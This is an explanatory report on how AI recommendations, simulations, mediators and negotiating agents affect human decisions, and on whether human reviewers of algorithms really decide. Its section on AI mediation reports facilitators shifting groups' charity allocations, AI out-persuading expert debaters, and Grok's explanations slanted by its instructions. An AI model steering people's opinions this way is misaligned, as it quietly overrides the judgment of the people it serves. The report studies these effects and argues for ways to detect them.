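The algorithm, language model and person together scored 0.534, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 for the better of two arrangements, the algorithm with only the person or with only the language model. The researchers chose the better arrangement for each game and then averaged the scores, so the 0.484 differs slightly from the 0.482 in the table. The improvement appeared only when people made each decision themselves. When they could only advise the model every four periods, the score was no better than without them.

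Participants changed the model's orders most after sudden jumps in demand. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on the way. The model sometimes missed this too, and participants ordered more to make up the shortfall. When selling a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could, and often did, reason about all these things, but it didn't always make the same mistakes as the participants.

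Average scores could rise even if nobody working with the model beat both their own solo result and the model's. Weak players could copy the model while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game twice, so the researchers could only calculate a minimum share of people who beat both. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score below 0.5 if each took the better of their own result and the model's, but only 40 per cent of those who worked with the model scored below 0.5. Then at least 30 per cent must have gained from working with it.

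By this method, at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants gained, depending on the game. Some of these gains could be due to luck, because the researchers compared single plays with the model's average over 100 runs. The average gain per person was statistically significant in only one of the three games.

The researchers also ran 1,320 games without people, which show how well AI responds to someone else's priorities. A shop should hold more stock if running out is much worse than having items left over. In the simplest case, a shop that earns *p* on each sale and pays *h* to store each unsold item should aim to have enough stock a fraction *p*/(*p* + *h*) of the time, a formula similar to the biopsy threshold. The fraction is 50 per cent if *p* and *h* are equal and 95 per cent if *p* is 19 times *h*.

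Between those two cases, the share of periods in which the algorithm had stock left over rose from 47 to 60 per cent. When the language model decided by itself, the share rose only from 74 to 76 per cent. The model detected changes in demand well, but its decisions took little account of how bad each kind of error would be, even though it had the figures.

### Simulating how people would respond

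A hospital choosing between two screening invitations might want to know how people would respond to each before it sends either. Researchers have tried to predict such responses by having language models imitate people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views, and each person then completed surveys and experiments. The researchers gave a language model the interview, the survey answers or both, and told it to respond as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

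They tested each simulation on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without giving it the person's answers. People don't always answer consistently, so the participants retook the survey two weeks later to provide a benchmark.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's first answers | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
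| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column helps to interpret a widely quoted result. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, cites an earlier finding that simulations based on interviews matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. For comparison, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent on the same kind of scale.

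Demographic details added almost nothing to that baseline. A simulation based on them agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time, but agreed 75 per cent of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person. A simulation based on interviews and surveys was closer to the real person than to the one with no information.

Richer information also made accuracy more equal across some groups. The gap between the political groups that the model simulated best and worst fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. But interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups, and the gap by religious attendance was wider in the combined simulation than in the demographic one.

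The simulated people's answers also varied less than real people's. Their standard deviation was 70 per cent of the real figure when the simulations were based on demographic details, and 87 per cent when they were based on interviews and surveys. The average can look right even when people with unusual views are largely missing. If a few patients would find one of the hospital's letters frightening, the simulation might not include them.

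Simulations were least reliable at predicting what people would do when money was at stake. In five economic games with real payments, even the simulations with the most information were no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Their choices were also closer to maximising earnings than the participants' choices were. An interview may give the model information about what someone values, but not about how they act when generosity costs them money.

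*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specialised system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, about 4.7 per cent of the system's simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. This error was small, but Claude Opus 5.5, a general model given only a few examples, did better with 3.3 per cent. A specialised system that does well on familiar surveys may therefore lose its advantage on new questions.

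### When a simulation's errors change the choice

Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with both their participants and the simulations of them. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.92, though from only five experiments), but they greatly exaggerated the effects. Simulations based on demographic details overstated them by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. One experiment had almost no effect on real people but a significant effect in the demographic simulation.

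Suppose a hospital runs a simulation that predicts attendance would be 10 percentage points higher if it invited patients by phone instead of by letter. Calls cost more, and the hospital has decided they are worthwhile only if they raise attendance by at least 3 points. Based on the simulation, it should call. But if the simulation exaggerates the effect fivefold, the real gain is 2 points and the hospital should send letters.

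The hospital can't just divide every simulated effect by five, because the exaggeration varies from one experiment to another. To learn how far off the simulation is for similar choices by similar patients, it has to compare simulated responses with real ones. It could call a few hundred patients, write to a few hundred others and compare the results with the simulation's prediction. If it can't do that, it can still use the simulation to find ideas worth testing, but it has no good way to tell whether a simulated effect of 10 points would be 10 points, 2 points or zero among real patients.

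### Proposing options

AI can also suggest options a person would have missed. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested a version of this with short stories. Writers who could get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, and the less creative writers gained the most. But their stories were more similar to one another than stories written without AI.

AI suggestions can help each person while leaving a group with fewer ideas. Suppose ten hospital teams are looking for ways to shorten waiting times, and each has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of a particularly good one. If they work independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one team will find it. If they instead all take their options from the same AI list, which has a 40 per cent chance of including it, each team's chance doubles, but the chance that any team finds it falls to 40 per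 cent.

Shared advice doesn't always make people's work more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues expected their AI assistants to make people's forecasts more similar and the combined forecast less accurate as a result, but their data did not consistently support this. Their participants could ask the assistant different things and had to produce a number, whereas the writers were looking for ideas to use. It is unclear how far either result applies to a team choosing between policies or treatments.

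A list can also restrict an individual's choice. In the biopsy example, a needless biopsy did 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer did 19. Suppose a patient has a 4 per cent chance of cancer, and the software offers her doctor two options, a biopsy or no further action. The doctor could also order a new scan in six months. Assume this third option does 0.1 units of harm to every patient, and another 5 to a patient whose cancer grows during the delay.

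| Option | Expected harm | On the software's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy now | 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 | Yes |
| No further action | 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 | Yes |
| New scan in six months | 0.1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.30 | No |

If the doctor considers only the two options on the list, she will compare them correctly and send the patient home, which has more than twice the expected harm of a new scan. A more accurate estimate of the chance of cancer wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the best option, a new scan, isn't on the list.

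Someone comparing options with AI has a better chance of noticing a missing one if she writes down her own before she sees the software's. She can also ask which options it considered and left out. For example, software might rank twenty treatments by survival, cost or time in hospital and display only the top three. A frail patient who cares most about staying at home might have chosen the treatment ranked fourth.

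## Does AI help groups coordinate?

A frail patient who wants to stay at home after treatment needs her daughter, her doctor and a home-care service to agree on a plan and carry it out. This takes three kinds of effort. First, they have to find out what the others know and want. For example, the daughter may be unable to lift her mother, and the service may have nobody free on Sundays. Second, they have to agree on who will do what. Third, each has to keep to the plan and find out in time if someone else hasn't.

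AI can most easily help groups by gathering information from their members. If everyone in a group of five talks to everyone else one-to-one, they need 10 conversations, and a thousand people would need 499,500. A mediator who talks to each person separately needs only five conversations for the small group and a thousand for the large one, and software can hold them all at once. AI can also make it easier to reach agreement by drafting terms that everyone might accept. It can do less to make people keep their promises. Software can record who promised what and send reminders, but a carer who promised to come on Sunday still has to turn up.

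### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for people who disagree about politics. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants write privately to the system and never talk to one another.

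A group of about five people might consider whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person takes five minutes to write an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds an election with the predicted rankings as votes, and shows the group the leading drafts.
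5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, which decides the winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
7. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements. Participants rank these too, then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

Suppose draft A supports lowering the age, draft C opposes it, and draft B proposes trying it in local elections first. The second model predicts these rankings:

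| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Drafts compete in pairs in the election. B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so B wins although only one person likes it best. But if the model wrongly predicts that the fifth person prefers A to B, A beats both B and C and wins instead. Participants can correct a wrong prediction of their own vote in this case only if they see B.

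### What it did for groups

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI also took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

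Criticism improved the statements. In three further samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured whichever came last, so the researchers had another 245 people compare statements generated with and without their criticisms. These participants preferred the statements generated with their criticisms.

The researchers measured how divided a group was by the gap between the shares of its members on each side of an issue, with a wider gap meaning less division. This gap grew by about 8 percentage points after people used the system. In a group of five that starts out split three to two, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. In 75 other groups, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement did not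 change.

Mediation itself may matter more than whether an AI provides it. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, though this analysis was exploratory. So the system's main advantage may be that it can mediate for groups that would otherwise have no mediator.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, went from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most real citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts, and the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group shares a mistake, the system can produce a statement that repeats it and that they all endorse.

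*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the choices of what to maximise, which data to train on and how to combine votes all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The voting-age example shows that the method of combining votes can change the outcome. When the model misreads the fifth person, A wins the election, although two of the five like it least. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would still choose B, which is nobody's last choice.

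### From five people to a thousand

No human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. A language model can read them all, but it is hard to check that the statement it writes reflects them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the ten groups. Residents could check each statement against the ten opinions or statements it was based on.

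This makes errors easier to find, but it could also remove a small minority's views early. Suppose 30 of the thousand residents use wheelchairs and each sits at a different table. If those tables' statements all leave out their wheelchair user's concern, the next stage won't include it. The final statement could then accurately reflect the statements it combines and still omit something 30 people said.

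Larger groups also take more of people's attention. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but it would automate people's part in the discussion by replacing what they say with a prediction of what they would say.

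### A colleague or a substitute

People in a company often coordinate because each knows only part of the problem. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran a field experiment at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product problems either alone or with a colleague, and either with or without AI.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment whose main result was that individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article about the experiment, adds that AI broke down barriers between areas of expertise and could fill roles normally associated with human colleagues.

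This result shows that AI can take a colleague's place, but it does not show that AI helps two people work together. Testing that would require comparing how much adding a colleague improves the work with and without AI. The improvement should be larger with AI if AI helps people coordinate, and smaller if AI supplies what the colleague would have supplied, even if pairs with AI still do best overall.

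Replacing a colleague with AI removes the work of coordinating with him, which may be worthwhile for a first proposal. But he may know something that nobody has written down, such as why a similar product failed in a factory trial. He may also have to make the product later, and be more willing to do so if he helped design it. A score for the proposal's quality would not measure that willingness. Several employees who consult the same AI may also bring similar ideas to the next meeting.

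### Notes that people have to approve

On the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

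In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that a single AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes shown widely in June 2026, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. They run Community Notes and built this writer. Over about a year, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes. Some of those posts would otherwise have had no note, but on others a person may have seen the AI's note and decided not to write one.

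An outside test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, with the smallest difference on the right. But 13 per cent of the AI's notes were shown to the public, compared with 18 per cent of those by people. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, but the share that would have been shown did not differ significantly between the AI's notes and people's.

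Here AI drafts the notes and people make the decision, so people's attention becomes the scarce resource. Miller and colleagues' AI writer is meant to save that attention. It learns from past ratings which notes people will find helpful, and it deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. This makes its notes more likely to win approval, but readers benefit only to the extent that raters can tell sound notes from ones that merely look sound.

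### Agents that search and bargain

Buyers and sellers face the same costs. Suppose a woman needs a plumber, and quotes for the job are spread evenly between £200 and £400. If she gets *n* quotes, the lowest will on average be 200 + 200/(*n* + 1) pounds. A second quote lowers the expected price from £300 to £267, and a third lowers it to £250. If each quote takes her an hour, and she values that hour at £20, she should stop at two. A personal AI agent that could get quotes for £1 each should collect 13, with an expected lowest price of £214. Including the cost of searching, her expected total would fall from about £307 to £227.

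An agent could also bargain for her. If she would pay at most £300 and the plumber would accept as little as £200, any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they split the £100 difference. An agent that bargains badly might agree to £290, which leaves her only £10 of that. It might also fail to reach a deal, which loses the whole £100, or agree to £320, which is worse for her than no deal.

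In experiments, stronger models avoided more of these failures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested AI agents on supply contracts and found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that a rational party would refuse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in consumer markets, users with less capable agents would lose significant sums to stronger agents. Both studies had AI agents bargain with each other, so they don't show how much real buyers would lose if they could inspect a deal before accepting it.

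Easier bargaining could therefore hurt some people. Fixed prices protect people who negotiate badly, because the shop charges everyone the same. If agents make it easy to negotiate every sale, sellers could drop fixed prices, and buyers who can't afford a good agent would pay more. Even a good agent needs information about what its user wants. Without its user's schedule, for example, it might choose the plumber with the lowest quote even if he can come only when she is at work.

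### Whoever drafts can steer

A mediator chooses which proposals to repeat and how to word them, so it can influence the result without voting. In the Habermas Machine experiments, researchers found no sign that slanted statements explained the changes in people's views, but a later experiment gives more reason for concern.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three hold five-minute text discussions about how to divide real money among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group talked with two styles of AI facilitator and without one. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But both changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget fell by 5.5 percentage points with one facilitator and 3.8 points with the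 other.

Transcripts suggest one way this can happen. The facilitators restated the splits participants proposed, and an unusual proposal may have looked more official after the AI repeated it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it included everyone, although some members dominated as much as before. In the smaller study, one facilitator wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

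An AI instructed to persuade can influence people more than these facilitators, which were supposed to be neutral. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

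The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it and studying what it would have said. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Under those limits it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. In a separate test, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

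Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading would do little to protect a group that votes straight after the discussion. The conversations were one-to-one between strangers, so they don't show how persuasive AI would be in a group where other members can answer it. But a mediator like the Habermas Machine also deals with each member privately, and nobody else sees what it tells her.

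### What a group needs to detect and reject steering

Members of a group need to know what instructions the mediator has and who wrote them, as well as that it is an AI, because checking its facts is not enough. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A chatbot can also persuade people without false claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed minds even though 95.7 per cent of its claims met the accuracy threshold. Telling people that it intended to persuade them reduced the effect.

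They also need to see what the draft is based on. If the patient's daughter can see everyone's original comments beside the proposed care plan, she can notice that the plan leaves out her remark about lifting. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the system's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct them. In the voting-age example, the fifth person could then point out that he prefers B to A before the system discards B. The group should also be able to add its own draft, because ranking the system's drafts can't restore an option that all of them omit.

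Groups will be unable to detect some steering themselves. A group that gives a charity 28 per cent of its money cannot know that it would have given 33.5 per cent without the facilitator. Parisi and colleagues detected this shift only by comparing many groups with and without a facilitator. Somebody outside the group has to make such comparisons, and may need access to the system's instructions to find the cause. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) did this for a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. It found a slant towards the anti-abortion side on posts about abortion, and traced it to one part of X's instructions to the model.

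Finally, members must be able to say no without too much difficulty. They need time to read the draft, a way to object without holding up everything else, and a fallback if they reject it. If the patient's daughter receives the care plan an hour before the hospital sends her mother home, she may sign it even if she sees exactly what is wrong with it.

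## Does the person who approves an AI's recommendation really decide?

If a patient's daughter signs the care plan an hour before her mother comes home, she has approved it with little chance to decide anything. Many organisations put staff in a similar position. Software recommends refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, and an employee must approve the recommendation before it takes effect. The employee is a human in the loop but may still have little influence on the outcome.

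### What approval needs

If software recommends that a warehouse manager dismiss a worker because he packs too few boxes, she needs five things for her approval to be a decision.

| What she needs | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Relevant information | She can see that his output fell while he was recovering from an injury |
| Time | She can look into his case before she has to answer |
| Competence | She knows how the software counts boxes and what it leaves out |
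| Authority to refuse | She can keep him on, and the company will act on her answer |
| An actual chance of refusing | She would refuse if she found a good reason to, even on a busy day with a boss who expects her to agree |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to prevent the harm. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", as is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. She can also lose control of her own actions without anyone forcing her, for example if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person can't stay focused.

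According to Sterz and colleagues, power, knowledge and self-control together also make someone morally responsible. If so, a reviewer who lacks any of the three is less able to prevent harm and less to blame when it happens.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer is deciding. A manager with reliable software should agree with it nearly every time, yet some official guidance treats agreeing too often as a sign that the algorithm is really making the decisions. The important question is whether she would have refused a wrong recommendation, and only wrong recommendations can reveal that. Researchers therefore test professionals by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

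### What professionals do with wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow the software's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a tumour because the software didn't mark it (an error of omission).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's real advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

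Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others (a difference of 14 points after adjustment). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct about 18 percentage points less often. The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

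Experience helps only to some extent. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
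|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap comes from right advice helping people. But wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below what people achieved on their own.

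Showing the AI's reasons has not been a reliable safeguard. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A newer experiment suggests why evidence can mislead as well as help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

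When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no cited source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. Trusting the citations was reasonable in general, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. The sample of wrong answers is small, though, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed convincing. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's.

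Other professionals defer less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, and these included all four that found no automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer on whether the share was above 25 per cent in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

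Judges often reject an algorithm's advice. In one trial that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who rejects recommendations that often is clearly not approving them automatically, but she may be rejecting the wrong ones.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 12 of the 20, which is a good result by the standards of these experiments. She also wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 29.

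- Without her, there would be 20 errors.
- With her, there are the 8 she missed and the 29 she introduced, or about 37.

The reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors, even though she agrees with the software about 96 per cent of the time and catches most of its mistakes. The software makes 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small rate of wrongful overrides adds many errors. To reduce the total, she would have to wrongly override fewer than 12 of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 1.2 per cent.

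As with the hundred scans, the more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The table compares three systems used by the same reviewer, who catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and overrides 3 per cent of correct ones.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors after review | Highest rate of wrongful overrides at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|
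| 100 | 67 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 37 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |

The reviewer removes a third of the worst system's errors but adds errors to the other two systems' results. This would not be apparent from her override rate. If she rejected 20 recommendations at random, she would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, but her decisions would include about 39 errors instead of none.

Chanda and colleagues report counts that allow the same calculation for real physicians. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 215 when unaided. Compared with accepting every CORA answer, their involvement added 36 errors. However, they were answering exam-style questions, with no patient who might have told them something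 CORA didn't know.

### What the count leaves out

Some errors are far worse than others. In the first example, the reviewer prevents 12 errors and causes about 29, so she does more good than harm if the errors she prevents are on average at least two and a half times as bad as the ones she causes. That could easily be true if the software recommends dismissals, since a wrong recommendation can cost an innocent worker his job. If the manager overrides a correct one, the company keeps a poor worker for a few more months and can review his case again.

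It could also be false. The 12 errors she catches may be the obvious ones, such as the software confusing two workers with the same name, and obvious errors are not always serious. The 8 she misses may include a worker whose figures look correct on her screen, but whose output fell because a supervisor gave him the heaviest orders after he complained about safety.

It also matters whether the errors fall on the same group. Twenty errors scattered among a thousand workers are bad luck, but if all twenty affect workers with a disability, the company is treating that group unfairly. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may never notice, so somebody has to look at all the cases together.

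### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Laws often require human review without evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

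Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and the evidence suggests that they usually override algorithms in harmful ways. For example, American judges have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. Documents that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it, and the measures they recommend, such as explanations, often don't help people find errors.

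He then argues that these rules can make a faulty system look acceptable without making it any safer. The public might refuse to accept an algorithm that makes serious mistakes if no one reviewed its output. Requiring a human reviewer lets the agency say that a person will correct the mistakes, even if the person can't.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it raises the court's own concerns. The contradiction may be less complete than he suggests, because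 a score could influence some sentences without having affected this one. But a judge may not know how much a score has influenced her, so it is difficult to check whether the court's safeguard works.

Some evidence counts against Green's view of reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified automated systems' errors, though they describe the research overall as mixed. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Studies of human error also tend to measure whether people predicted an outcome correctly, but a judge may depart from a prediction for other reasons, such as what jail would do to a defendant's children.

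Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if people often need to override it or if it ignores something important. Another reply is that this solution works for factors somebody could have foreseen, but less well for rare circumstances, like those of the worker given the heaviest orders after he complained, because nobody can list them all in advance. An agency might reasonably use software that handles ordinary cases well and have people look for the exceptions.

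Green does not want to abandon human review, and he says it is an open question how much it could improve. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed review works, and obtain public approval before they start. So his disagreement with his critics is largely about who has to prove what. His requirements seem right even if reviewers are better than he thinks, because the calculation above shows how a conscientious reviewer can make results worse without anyone noticing.

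### Who takes the blame

Weak review can still be useful to the organisation that sets it up, because it provides someone to blame. M. C. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the people who built or chose it.

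Green describes a case that partly fits. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, in the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects.

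The detective could have looked for other evidence, and Green accepts that the operators could have investigated more thoroughly. But other people chose the system, whose matches were nearly all wrong, and blaming only the operators leaves those people out.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more precise way to examine such cases. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises:

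- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

In both conditions, the "system" can include the people who work with the software. In Detroit, the relevant reason for an arrest was evidence that the man had committed the crime. The software responded only to how similar two faces looked, so the police had to judge whether there was such evidence. They arrested him even though the match was clearly wrong, so the system failed the tracking condition because the arrest did not respond to the reasons against it.

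Tracing requires someone who understood the system and could influence it. The detective could have prevented the arrest, but he may not have known how often the matches were wrong. The chief and other senior staff could have limited how officers used the matches, or stopped using the system. If they knew its error rate before the arrest, tracing leads to them, and to anyone at the companies who knew and could have acted. If nobody with that power understood the system, tracing failed too, and disciplining the detective would not fix that failure.

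People in such positions may not feel responsible themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. A reviewer who feels this way may take less care, even though others will blame her if something goes wrong.

### What the law asks of reviewers

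Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
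- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or bodies, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for the police where this would be disproportionate. The two-person rule might have helped in Detroit if the second person had checked evidence other than the same two photographs.

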